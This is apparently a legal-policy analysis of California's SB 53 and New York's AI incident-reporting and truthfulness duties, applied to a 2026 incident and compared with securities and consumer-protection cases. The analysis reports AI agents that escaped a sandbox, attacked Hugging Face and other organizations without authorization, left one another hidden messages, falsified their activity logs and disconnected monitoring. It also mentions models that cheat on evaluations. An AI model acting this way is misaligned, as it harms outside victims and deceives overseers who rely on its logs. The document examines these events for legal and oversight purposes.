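In both states, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short and plain description, and must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements in a few sentences. It doesn't have to explain the cause, name the safeguards that failed or attach any logs. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

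It is unclear when California's 15 days begin. If a developer learns on June 1 that a model has disabled a monitoring program, but decides only on July 1 that this demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk, it could argue that it discovered the critical safety incident in July. New York leaves less room for this argument, because the 72 hours also begin when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't yet reached a conclusion.

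Neither statute imposes a general duty to monitor models for such facts. A large developer must do the monitoring its framework describes, but if the framework promises little monitoring, the developer may discover few incidents and so report few.

The 24-hour rule also may not cover some emergencies, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control inside a hospital's computer network and is about to shut down ventilators. The developer would have strong reason to call the authorities, but SB 53 might not require it to, because the loss of control category does not apply until someone is hurt.

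Members of the public can also report incidents in both states, so Hugging Face could have reported the July intrusion itself. OES and DIGIT must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### Internal-use summaries and confidentiality

Large frontier developers must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers often use a model internally before they release it, so officials could learn from these summaries about dangers that no public system card yet describes.

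SB 53 does not define internal use. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggests the term may refer to updates or modifications of a model. A broader reading that includes employees running a model for research, programming or tests fits the statute better. The framework's section on internal use must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight, which can happen without any update.

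A developer must summarize "any assessment", so one that has assessed nothing may have nothing to send. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) argues that if no rule sets a minimum for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. Requiring developers to follow a framework solves only part of this problem, because they choose the method.

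An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers' internal risk assessments public. The enacted law exempts the summaries of those assessments and the incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. New York has a similar exemption, but it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the state's General Business Law, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a mistake left over from copying California's structure.

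The case for secrecy is strongest for security details. An incident report might describe an unfixed software flaw, and a summary might reveal what an unreleased model can do. California officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they pass incident reports to other parts of government. Developers may also be more candid if competitors cannot read their reports.

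Secrecy also makes false statements harder to catch. The truthfulness duty covers the confidential summaries, but only someone who has read both a summary and the matching system card can notice that they disagree. SB 53 restricts access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. It lets OES send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but its list of what OES may send doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York lets DIGIT share both. Arnold and Llerena argue that restrictions like California's waste much of the information's value, because the federal government will often be better placed to act on it.

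### What the agents did

OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test.

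Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were involved and said so publicly the next day.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. The agents had left one another hidden messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

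### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The weight theft and loss of control categories both require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any. OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, but that alone does not satisfy the loss of control category.

The catastrophic harm category requires "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On the natural reading, which Arnold and Llerena share, such a risk materializes only when the harm exceeds the statute's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face intrusion fell far below that threshold.

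Smaller harm arguably counts too. Suppose an agent attacks a bank's network without human oversight and could have destroyed $3 billion of property, but engineers stop it after $40 million of damage. On this reading, the risk materialized when the attack began, and the $40 million is the resulting harm. The category itself includes no minimum amount of harm. If a risk materialized only when a catastrophe occurred, the words "harm resulting from" would add little. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally, and a report is most useful before a catastrophe happens.

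The natural reading is still probably right, because people do not usually say a risk of a billion-dollar loss has materialized when the loss was a small fraction of that. Even on the broader reading, the state would have to show a foreseeable and material risk that this intrusion, or one like it, would cause catastrophic damage. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, and property includes intangible property such as data. But Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and little public evidence suggests it could have exceeded $1 billion.

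#### The deception category

The deception category is the most plausible basis for a duty to report. One of its conditions is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. An agent that escapes through a software flaw defeats a control but does not necessarily deceive anyone. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified logs make deception much easier to argue, but it would still matter whether the false entries were meant to defeat OpenAI's monitoring or to do something else, such as satisfy the program that scored the test.

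The behavior must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking on set tasks inside a sandbox, not to find out whether agents would falsify their logs. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider this condition arguably met. KQED's article reads the exclusion too broadly when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the filters off encourages a model to get around any obstacle, though that reply would be stronger if the agents had stayed inside the sandbox.

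The last condition is the hardest to meet. The incident must have happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute does not specify a baseline for the increase. If the baseline is what people believed before July, the state can reasonably argue that the incident meets the condition. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company while evading their developer's control, and both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control are on the list of conduct that can create catastrophic risk.

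OpenAI could answer that the incident revealed a weak sandbox and models without their usual filters, and that neither is much evidence about the chance of 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident is too remote from harm on that scale to meet this condition easily. They object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident shows deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, and that reporting is meant to produce this information.

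Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, which contained the strongest public evidence of deception. OES may have had other information, and its conclusion may still be correct. But no court has interpreted the definition, and the evidence published by September makes it less clear than Snow suggested that the intrusion fell outside the deception category.

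#### The deadline, if the duty had applied

If OpenAI had to report the incident and discovered it on July 20, California's deadline was August 4. If New York's rule had been in force, its deadline would have been July 23.

OpenAI's public post on July 21 came before both dates. A public post does not satisfy the duty to report to OES, but officials probably learned more from this one than they would have from the required form. Arnold and Llerena's remaining questions include how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions OpenAI gave the agents, how long it took to detect the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A complete report under SB 53 would not have had to answer any of these.

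The choice of July 20 also favors OpenAI. Mission Local reported that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity met the definition of a critical safety incident, a separate deadline could have passed in the spring or early summer. But irregular activity does not necessarily meet that definition, and the investigators examined only June 26 through July 13.

### Other intrusions

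On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also gained access to outside systems during tests. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that three organizations were affected. With no reported injuries and no catastrophic harm, the deception category would again be the only realistic basis for a duty to report. Reaching three organizations instead of one makes the event more serious, but it doesn't show that the models deceived Anthropic.

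OpenAI learned in August that its agents had gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and told the Australian government on September 10. If SB 53 had required a report, one filed that day would have been late unless OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after August 26. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed by September 3 even if OpenAI had learned the necessary facts on August 31. Neither deadline would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because both apply to reports to American authorities.

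Mission Local also describes incidents at Meta and one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The German incident became public only in September, about four months later, when Reuters reported it. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence that companies will disclose serious incidents without being forced to, because the victim had already gone public.

### Has anyone filed a report?

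No developer appears to have said publicly that it has reported a critical safety incident to OES. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face. Those authorities may or may not include OES. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes a similar statement that OpenAI had notified affected organizations and published its findings.

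OES does not appear to have published any reports or figures either. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for confidential submissions. As of May 2026, the page gave no count of submissions received. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

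OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, beginning on January 1, 2027. These reports may contain only anonymized and aggregated information. If OES received no qualifying incident reports in 2026, its first annual report could contain almost nothing about incidents, even though agents broke into several organizations that year.

The state has other ways to get information. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The attorneys general of fifteen other states had already told the company to preserve its records, in a letter on Iowa Attorney General letterhead (2026). A subpoena can demand logs, emails and test plans, which an incident report does not have to include, but officials can investigate an incident only if they know it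 happened.

### Should developers report near misses?

A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable. Models often break rules during tests, and METR has found that they routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, developers would send OES large numbers of trivial reports, and officials might overlook the important ones. Engineers would also have to do paperwork while trying to contain a problem. Each report that describes a security weakness also creates another copy of that information that could be stolen.

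The argument for including near misses is that, under the current definition, most reports would arrive too late to be of much use. If an AI system killed 50 people, the state would already know before it received a report. An escape that hurts nobody can reveal the same weakness while there is still time to fix it. Such incidents are also more common than catastrophes, so officials could look for patterns in them, such as several developers relying on the same faulty software.

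Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report the events that would most change what officials or the public believe about the risks, including unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures. They would keep the reports brief and set urgent deadlines only for the most severe cases. Developers could file many of the other reports periodically, and could sometimes combine and anonymize incidents. These measures would ease much of the concern about paperwork, though officials would still need enough staff and expertise to use the reports.

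In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. According to Engadget, OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would close the gap for developers that don't look for incidents, and the law would apply even if no one was injured. But the proposal might still not cover a model that escaped its sandbox and reached the internet without threatening an outsider's confidential data, even if the escape revealed a serious weakness.

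On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should cover. The recommendations were due on November 16. Two days later, his office announced the state's next steps in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). An executive order cannot change the definition in SB 53, so changing it would require legislation.

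Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say in their November 2026 Carnegie report that California will need to ensure that developers report "sufficient information on serious incidents" to the government. They say that how officials sort and prioritize incident information is one of the early design choices that will shape SB 53 for years. "Serious incidents" need not include every near miss. But SB 53 probably does not require developers to report most cases of unauthorized access to external databases, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count among the documented risks.

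The case for a wider definition is stronger, as long as the added category is concrete. A rule could require a short confidential notice whenever a model enters an outside organization's system without permission or escapes an environment meant to contain it. A developer could apply this rule without deciding whether the model intended to deceive anyone or how much catastrophic risk had increased. Failed attempts to cheat on a test would not count. Existing confidentiality rules already address the danger of exposing security details, and a short notice need not explain how to repeat an attack.

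A wider reporting duty would need to come with a monitoring duty. Otherwise, the developers that searched hardest for incidents would report the most and look the least safe, which would give every developer a reason to search less.

### What a report can establish

An incident report can establish that an event occurred, but not how likely another one is. If a developer reports three escapes in a year, the rate is about one in 100 if it ran 300 comparable tests, but about one in a million if it ran 3 million. Monitoring may also miss some escapes. If it catches only a third of them, three reports suggest about nine escapes. Neither statute requires the developer to report how many tests it ran or to estimate how many escapes its monitoring missed.

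The absence of reports is also weak evidence of safety. If each test independently had a 0.3 percent chance of an escape, a developer would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 tests without one. Agents that communicate are not independent, however. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which someone could count as one incident or as hundreds. Fixing the flaw that let them out would change the odds for later tests, and the earlier count can't be used to estimate by how much.

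A report creates a dated record of what the developer knew, which can matter later when a court has to decide under the truthfulness duty whether a statement was reasonable. Suppose a developer reports in March that a model escaped its sandbox and falsified its logs, then writes in a May system card that its test environments reliably contain its models. If the May statement concerns how the developer manages catastrophic risk, the March report would make it hard to defend unless the developer had fixed the problem and tested the fix.

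## SolarWinds and Florida's suit against OpenAI: how courts judge statements about safety

No court appears to have interpreted SB 53's truthfulness duty, and New York's version does not take effect until January 2027. For now, the best guide is older law on misleading statements. Federal securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors, in words close to SB 53's, and state consumer-protection laws prohibit them from misleading customers. These are only analogies, because a California court would not have to follow either when interpreting SB 53, and both developed around people deciding whether to buy, sell or vote on something.

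The securities rules are easiest to compare when applied to one sentence. Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "We judge the risk of catastrophic harm from this model to be low."

### When an omitted fact is material

*TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned a takeover. National Industries had bought about a third of TSC's voting stock, placed its nominees on the board and then proposed to acquire TSC's assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document sent to shareholders before they voted on the deal left out facts about how much control National already had. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider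 the fact important, because it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. Shareholders who sold stock before the merger was announced missed the higher price. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude.

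This second rule matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. If a developer's own staff put the chance at 1 in 200 that the model will help someone kill 1,000 people within a year, "low" fairly describes the probability. But the expected toll is five deaths a year, and most readers would want to know the estimate. Under *Basic*, the developer couldn't dismiss the estimate as immaterial just because the attack would probably never happen. If the estimate were 1 in 10 million, omitting it would matter much less.

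The total mix also includes what the developer says elsewhere. Omitting the estimate from the system card might not matter if the card linked to a risk report that discussed the estimate prominently. SB 53 doesn't say whose total mix counts, but the Legislature wanted to inform the public about catastrophic risk, not just help customers choose a product.

### When an opinion misleads

"We judge" makes the developer's sentence an opinion, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in a stock offering that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued Omnicare over payments from drug manufacturers, which the government considered kickbacks. Investors then sued too, but they did not claim that Omnicare's executives had doubted that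 the contracts were legal.

The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion is false if the speaker does not hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false fact. For example, "We judge the risk to be low because the model failed all ten of our tests" is false if the model passed one.

A sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out how it was formed. Readers of a formal document expect its opinions to have a suitable basis. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers advised the opposite. But a company does not have to mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, leaving out the doubts would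 not necessarily mislead anyone.

By the same reasoning, a developer that says it considers a model's risk low implies that it has looked into the question. If it ran no tests, the statement would mislead even if the developer believed it and the model was harmless. The statement would also mislead if the company's biosecurity team had concluded that the risk was high and executives had overruled the team without disclosing it. One dissenter on a team of seven would probably not make the statement misleading.

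The pathogen example, with its two weeks of tests and no fine-tuning, is harder to judge. Kagan wrote that readers understand an opinion in light of the text around it and the customs of the industry. If careful developers routinely fine-tune a model before judging its biological risk, readers may assume this developer did too. The same sentence can imply more investigation as industry practice improves, even though SB 53 sets no testing standard.

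*Omnicare* also shows how hard such a claim is to bring. An investor has to identify particular facts about the inquiry the company did or didn't conduct, which Kagan called "no small task". Outsiders would have the same difficulty with a system card, because they usually can't see who ran the tests or who objected to the conclusion. A state attorney general can demand internal records, but needs a reason to look.

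### Half-truths and silence

*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) concerned an omission from a company's public filings. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids in large tanks, including a heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulfur in shipping fuel that threatened demand for this oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its stock fell about 41 percent.

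Moab, an investor, argued that federal rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat and that its silence was therefore fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main securities fraud rule that covers misleading statements, a company is liable for a half-truth but not for a pure omission. A half-truth is an accurate statement that leaves out something the listener needs to understand it correctly. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert and makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

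A developer that never mentions catastrophic risk has not told a half-truth. Once it says "We judge the risk to be low," it has to include whatever a reader needs to avoid being misled. If the model failed ten official tests but succeeded in an eleventh, unofficial one, describing only the ten would be a half-truth.

The Court in *Macquarie* also held only that leaving out required information was not by itself this kind of fraud. The SEC could still enforce the disclosure rule. SB 53 similarly separates the duty to publish from the duty to be truthful. A large frontier developer that published no summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments would break the duty to publish, but a court following *Macquarie* might find no misleading statement. If the developer published a selective summary, it could violate the truthfulness duty too.

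### SEC v. SolarWinds

*SEC v. SolarWinds* is closer to a dispute over an AI developer's framework, because it concerned a company's published account of how it controlled a technical risk. SolarWinds sells network management software. In December 2020, it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its main product, Orion. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the affected updates. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence.

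In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal securities law, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The SEC's main claim concerned a "Security Statement" that had been on the company's website since 2017. SolarWinds wrote there that it followed a recognized cybersecurity framework, developed its software securely, monitored its network, enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required.

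The SEC alleged that the company's records contradicted this description. It alleged that many employees had administrator rights they did not need, and that one account used to distribute software had the password "solarwinds123". It also quoted an internal presentation in which Brown warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. Brown had helped prepare the Security Statement, so the SEC could argue that he knew both what the company said and what its records showed.

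#### What survived and what failed

On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to proceed, mainly because of what SolarWinds had said about access and passwords. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Engelmayer decided only that the SEC would have a case if it proved them.

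SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, not investors. Judge Engelmayer replied that anyone could read it on the public website, so it was part of the total mix of information available to investors. Security was also central to SolarWinds's business, because its software ran inside customers' networks. A court could give the same answer to an AI developer that argued it wrote a system card only for programmers.

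Engelmayer dismissed most of the other claims. He considered SolarWinds' praise of its own commitment to security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts to be puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. He found the company's warnings in its SEC filings that it could suffer a cyberattack general but adequate. He also rejected the claims about how SolarWinds first described the attack to investors, because he thought those claims relied too much on hindsight.

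The SEC also argued that SolarWinds's poor cybersecurity itself violated the duty of public companies to maintain "internal accounting controls". Engelmayer held that the phrase refers to financial accounting. The SEC therefore could not use the accounting rule to punish SolarWinds for having bad passwords, though it could pursue the company for what it had said about them.

#### How the case ended

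The SEC never had to prove its allegations at trial. After the two sides exchanged evidence, SolarWinds argued that it had the controls it described and that the SEC had mistaken individual lapses for a general failure. The parties reached a settlement in principle in July 2025. In November, the SEC agreed to dismiss the case permanently, and SolarWinds and Brown paid no penalty. The SEC said that it was exercising its discretion and that the dismissal did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

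The ruling is an early decision by one trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it. Still, a court would plausibly treat similar facts at a frontier developer the same way. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that only a few employees can copy its model weights, while its own security audit finds that 600 can. The framework makes a specific claim about a control, and the audit contradicts it. "We take security extremely seriously" would probably be puffery. "We judge the risk to be low" is less specific than the claim about weights, but a court would have more trouble dismissing it as puffery because system cards exist partly to report such judgments.

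SolarWinds's defense about individual lapses would also be less useful under SB 53. A company that writes "we enforce strong passwords" can argue that it was describing a general policy, not promising that every password was strong. A large developer could defend a statement the same way, but that argument would not excuse a failure to follow its framework, because even a single lapse can violate the duty to comply.

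Most of the SEC's evidence came from people inside SolarWinds who had looked for weaknesses and written them down. Security executives who supported the company warned that suits like this would discourage people from doing so. If SolarWinds had never examined its access controls, the SEC would have had fewer damaging documents to quote. *Omnicare* partly addresses this concern, because a specific statement about a control can imply that somebody checked it.

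### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

State consumer-protection laws apply to companies even when their statements never influence an investor. On June 1, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) described this as the first suit by a state against Altman and OpenAI.

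Three of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) allege unfair or unconscionable practices, and others allege negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The third count is closest to a truthfulness duty. It alleges deception under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which covers representations, omissions and practices "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment".

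#### The statements Florida attacks

Florida objects to several kinds of statement:

- OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission";
- a company post stating that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default";
- advertisements that present ChatGPT as a capable helper for running a farm, managing health care or repairing a car, without disclosing that it can make mistakes;
- Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

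The state alleges that these statements misled the public about a product that is often unreliable and sometimes dangerous. It cites studies of inaccurate answers and unsafe advice to teenagers, as well as lawsuits over suicides and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. It also alleges that ChatGPT itself deceives people by using first-person pronouns and emotional language to suggest human qualities it lacks. No court appears to have decided whether any of the statements was deceptive.

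Some of these statements would hold up better than others under the kind of analysis Engelmayer applied to SolarWinds, although Florida law is not securities law. "Core to our mission" looks like puffery. OpenAI could also defend "helps keep teens safe" by pointing to safeguards that help, even if they sometimes fail. But "by default" suggests protection that works without a parent doing anything. Florida alleges that the parental controls introduced in September 2025 work only if a family links accounts, and that the free version does not verify ages. If OpenAI had no other effective protection for teenagers, Florida's case on this sentence would be fairly strong. The omission theory about advertising is broader, because almost any advertisement for a chatbot leaves out many ways it can go wrong. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT has long carried a notice that it makes mistakes.

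#### The allegation about safety tests

The allegation most relevant to frontier AI law concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Florida alleges that the company moved up the launch to get ahead of Google and replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation. According to the complaint, safety staff asked for more time and Altman personally overruled them. Members of the team that assessed catastrophic risks allegedly admitted later that the process had been "squeezed".

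Florida argues from this that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. But the state's account of OpenAI's marketing quotes no statement that GPT-4o's testing was adequate. Florida may find one during the case, or argue that general assurances about safety implied that the testing was adequate. Without such a statement, the state has better evidence that OpenAI tested too little than that it lied about how much it tested. The count alleging unfair practices, which include offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, may fit these facts better.

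Under SB 53, a large developer that released GPT-4o today would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which would make the missing statement easier to find. Whether a one-week evaluation violated the law would depend on what the developer had promised in its framework.

Florida's account of what happened inside OpenAI relies heavily on journalism, court testimony and former employees. This evidence came largely from people who had chosen to talk or whom another lawsuit had forced to testify. The state could read OpenAI's advertisements itself, and it alleges its facts about the company's public statements from personal knowledge. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief".

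#### OpenAI's defense and the state of the case

OpenAI first contested which court should hear the suit. It moved the case to federal court on July 2 because one count relies on alleged violations of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. OpenAI argued that applying this law to AI services raised a new question of federal law and that states could enforce it only in federal court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida replied that it was using these violations as one basis for a claim under state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Altman has separately reserved the right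 to argue that Florida courts have no jurisdiction over him.

None of these arguments addresses whether OpenAI's statements misled anyone. OpenAI's position on some of the underlying harms is clearer from private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. It argued in those cases that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In November, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. If these arguments succeeded in Florida's case, they could defeat the design-defect counts. They would be weaker against the deception count, because a company can mislead consumers about a service as well as a product.

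On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that went far beyond correcting advertisements. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reported that he wanted to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. He also asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had not yet ruled. A later overview, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, mentions the request but no ruling.

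#### Texas follows

Texas filed a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman on October 23 under the state's deceptive-practices law and a law on protecting children online. It alleged that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. OpenAI responded that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce its risks (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

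IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* reports that Texas wants a court-approved independent evaluator to review and approve each new model before OpenAI releases it to Texans. If the evaluator could refuse approval, this would come close to a safety showing, which California and New York decided not to require of any developer. Texas is asking a judge to impose this review on OpenAI alone, as a remedy for deception.

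Courts usually tailor an injunction to the violation they have found. If the only violation were a misleading statement about teenagers, the natural remedy would be to correct the statement or improve the protections it described. An order requiring approval of every new model would be much harder to justify. Florida has a better argument for such an order under its unfairness and public nuisance claims, because those concern the alleged danger itself.

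### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

On August 3, 2026, Uthmeier and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to Altman about the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Iowa led the group, and its attorney general's press release, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), presented the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but they did not identify a particular false statement.

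In the letter on Iowa Attorney General letterhead, the attorneys general alleged that OpenAI had ignored warnings. Relying on press reports, they wrote that an agent had earlier left notes on how to escape internal constraints, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from their evaluations. They also alleged that OpenAI did not know its agent had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

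Under a truthfulness duty, the relevance of these allegations would depend on what the developer had said. A developer does not mislead anyone merely by failing to notice an escape. But if it had published a statement that it monitored its agents closely, the disconnected systems could show that the statement was false. If it had written "we judge the risk of an escape to be low", readers might have needed to know about the notes to understand the basis for that opinion.

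The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including its policies for safe testing, employees' concerns about safeguards, and documents about its public statements on the intrusion. An investigator could use these records to compare what OpenAI knew with what it said. The attorneys general warned that if a lawsuit followed, courts could penalize the company for failing to keep the evidence. Such a warning can stop a company from deleting records, but it doesn't help if the company never logged its tests. Alabama went further later that month and issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

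In the letter, the attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it "shows that it can conduct such activities in a controlled and responsible way". That would put the burden on OpenAI, as a safety showing would. But the letter does not bind OpenAI as a court order would, and the attorneys general named no statute that requires such a demonstration. Stopping the tests could also make the risk harder to understand, since developers use them to find out what their models can do.

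### How SB 53 differs from general deception law

Even before SB 53, California could sue a company for deceiving consumers. The law's new truthfulness duty matters where it covers statements or conduct that older laws don't cover well.

| | Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Florida's deceptive-practices law | SB 53's truthfulness duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Reasonable investors | Consumers acting reasonably | Not specified |
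| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | None for a violation; penalties require that the company knew or should have known | None, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| Harm | Private investors must prove a loss; the SEC need not | The statement must be likely to mislead consumers to their detriment | None |
| Main remedies for the government | Civil penalties and injunctions | Up to $10,000 per willful violation, injunctions and restitution | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |

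A customer who buys an AI model to write software might not care whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen, and might suffer no detriment as a customer from a false claim that it couldn't. The people at risk may never have used the model or read its system card. SB 53 covers the false claim anyway, even in a confidential summary that no consumer or investor sees.

SB 53's state-of-mind standard is closer to the one in Florida's law than to the one for securities fraud. A developer that makes an honest but careless statement has a defense under Rule 10b-5 unless it was reckless. SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't protect that developer if the statement was unreasonable, and Florida's "should have known" standard for penalties produces a similar result.

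Florida relies heavily on injuries and deaths to show why OpenAI's statements mattered. California can enforce SB 53 before anyone is hurt, which is a significant advantage for catastrophic risk because a law that applied only after the harm would come too late. But most of Florida's claims, such as those about teenagers, health advice and individual violence, do not concern catastrophic risk, so states will still need general consumer law for them.

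General law may also be more expensive to break. New Mexico won a $375 million penalty against Meta after a jury found 75,000 violations, or $5,000 each. At Florida's maximum of $10,000, the same number of violations would cost $750 million, though Florida would have to persuade a court to count violations by the thousand. SB 53 allows a larger penalty for one violation, $1 million, but a misleading sentence in a system card might count only once, however many people read it.

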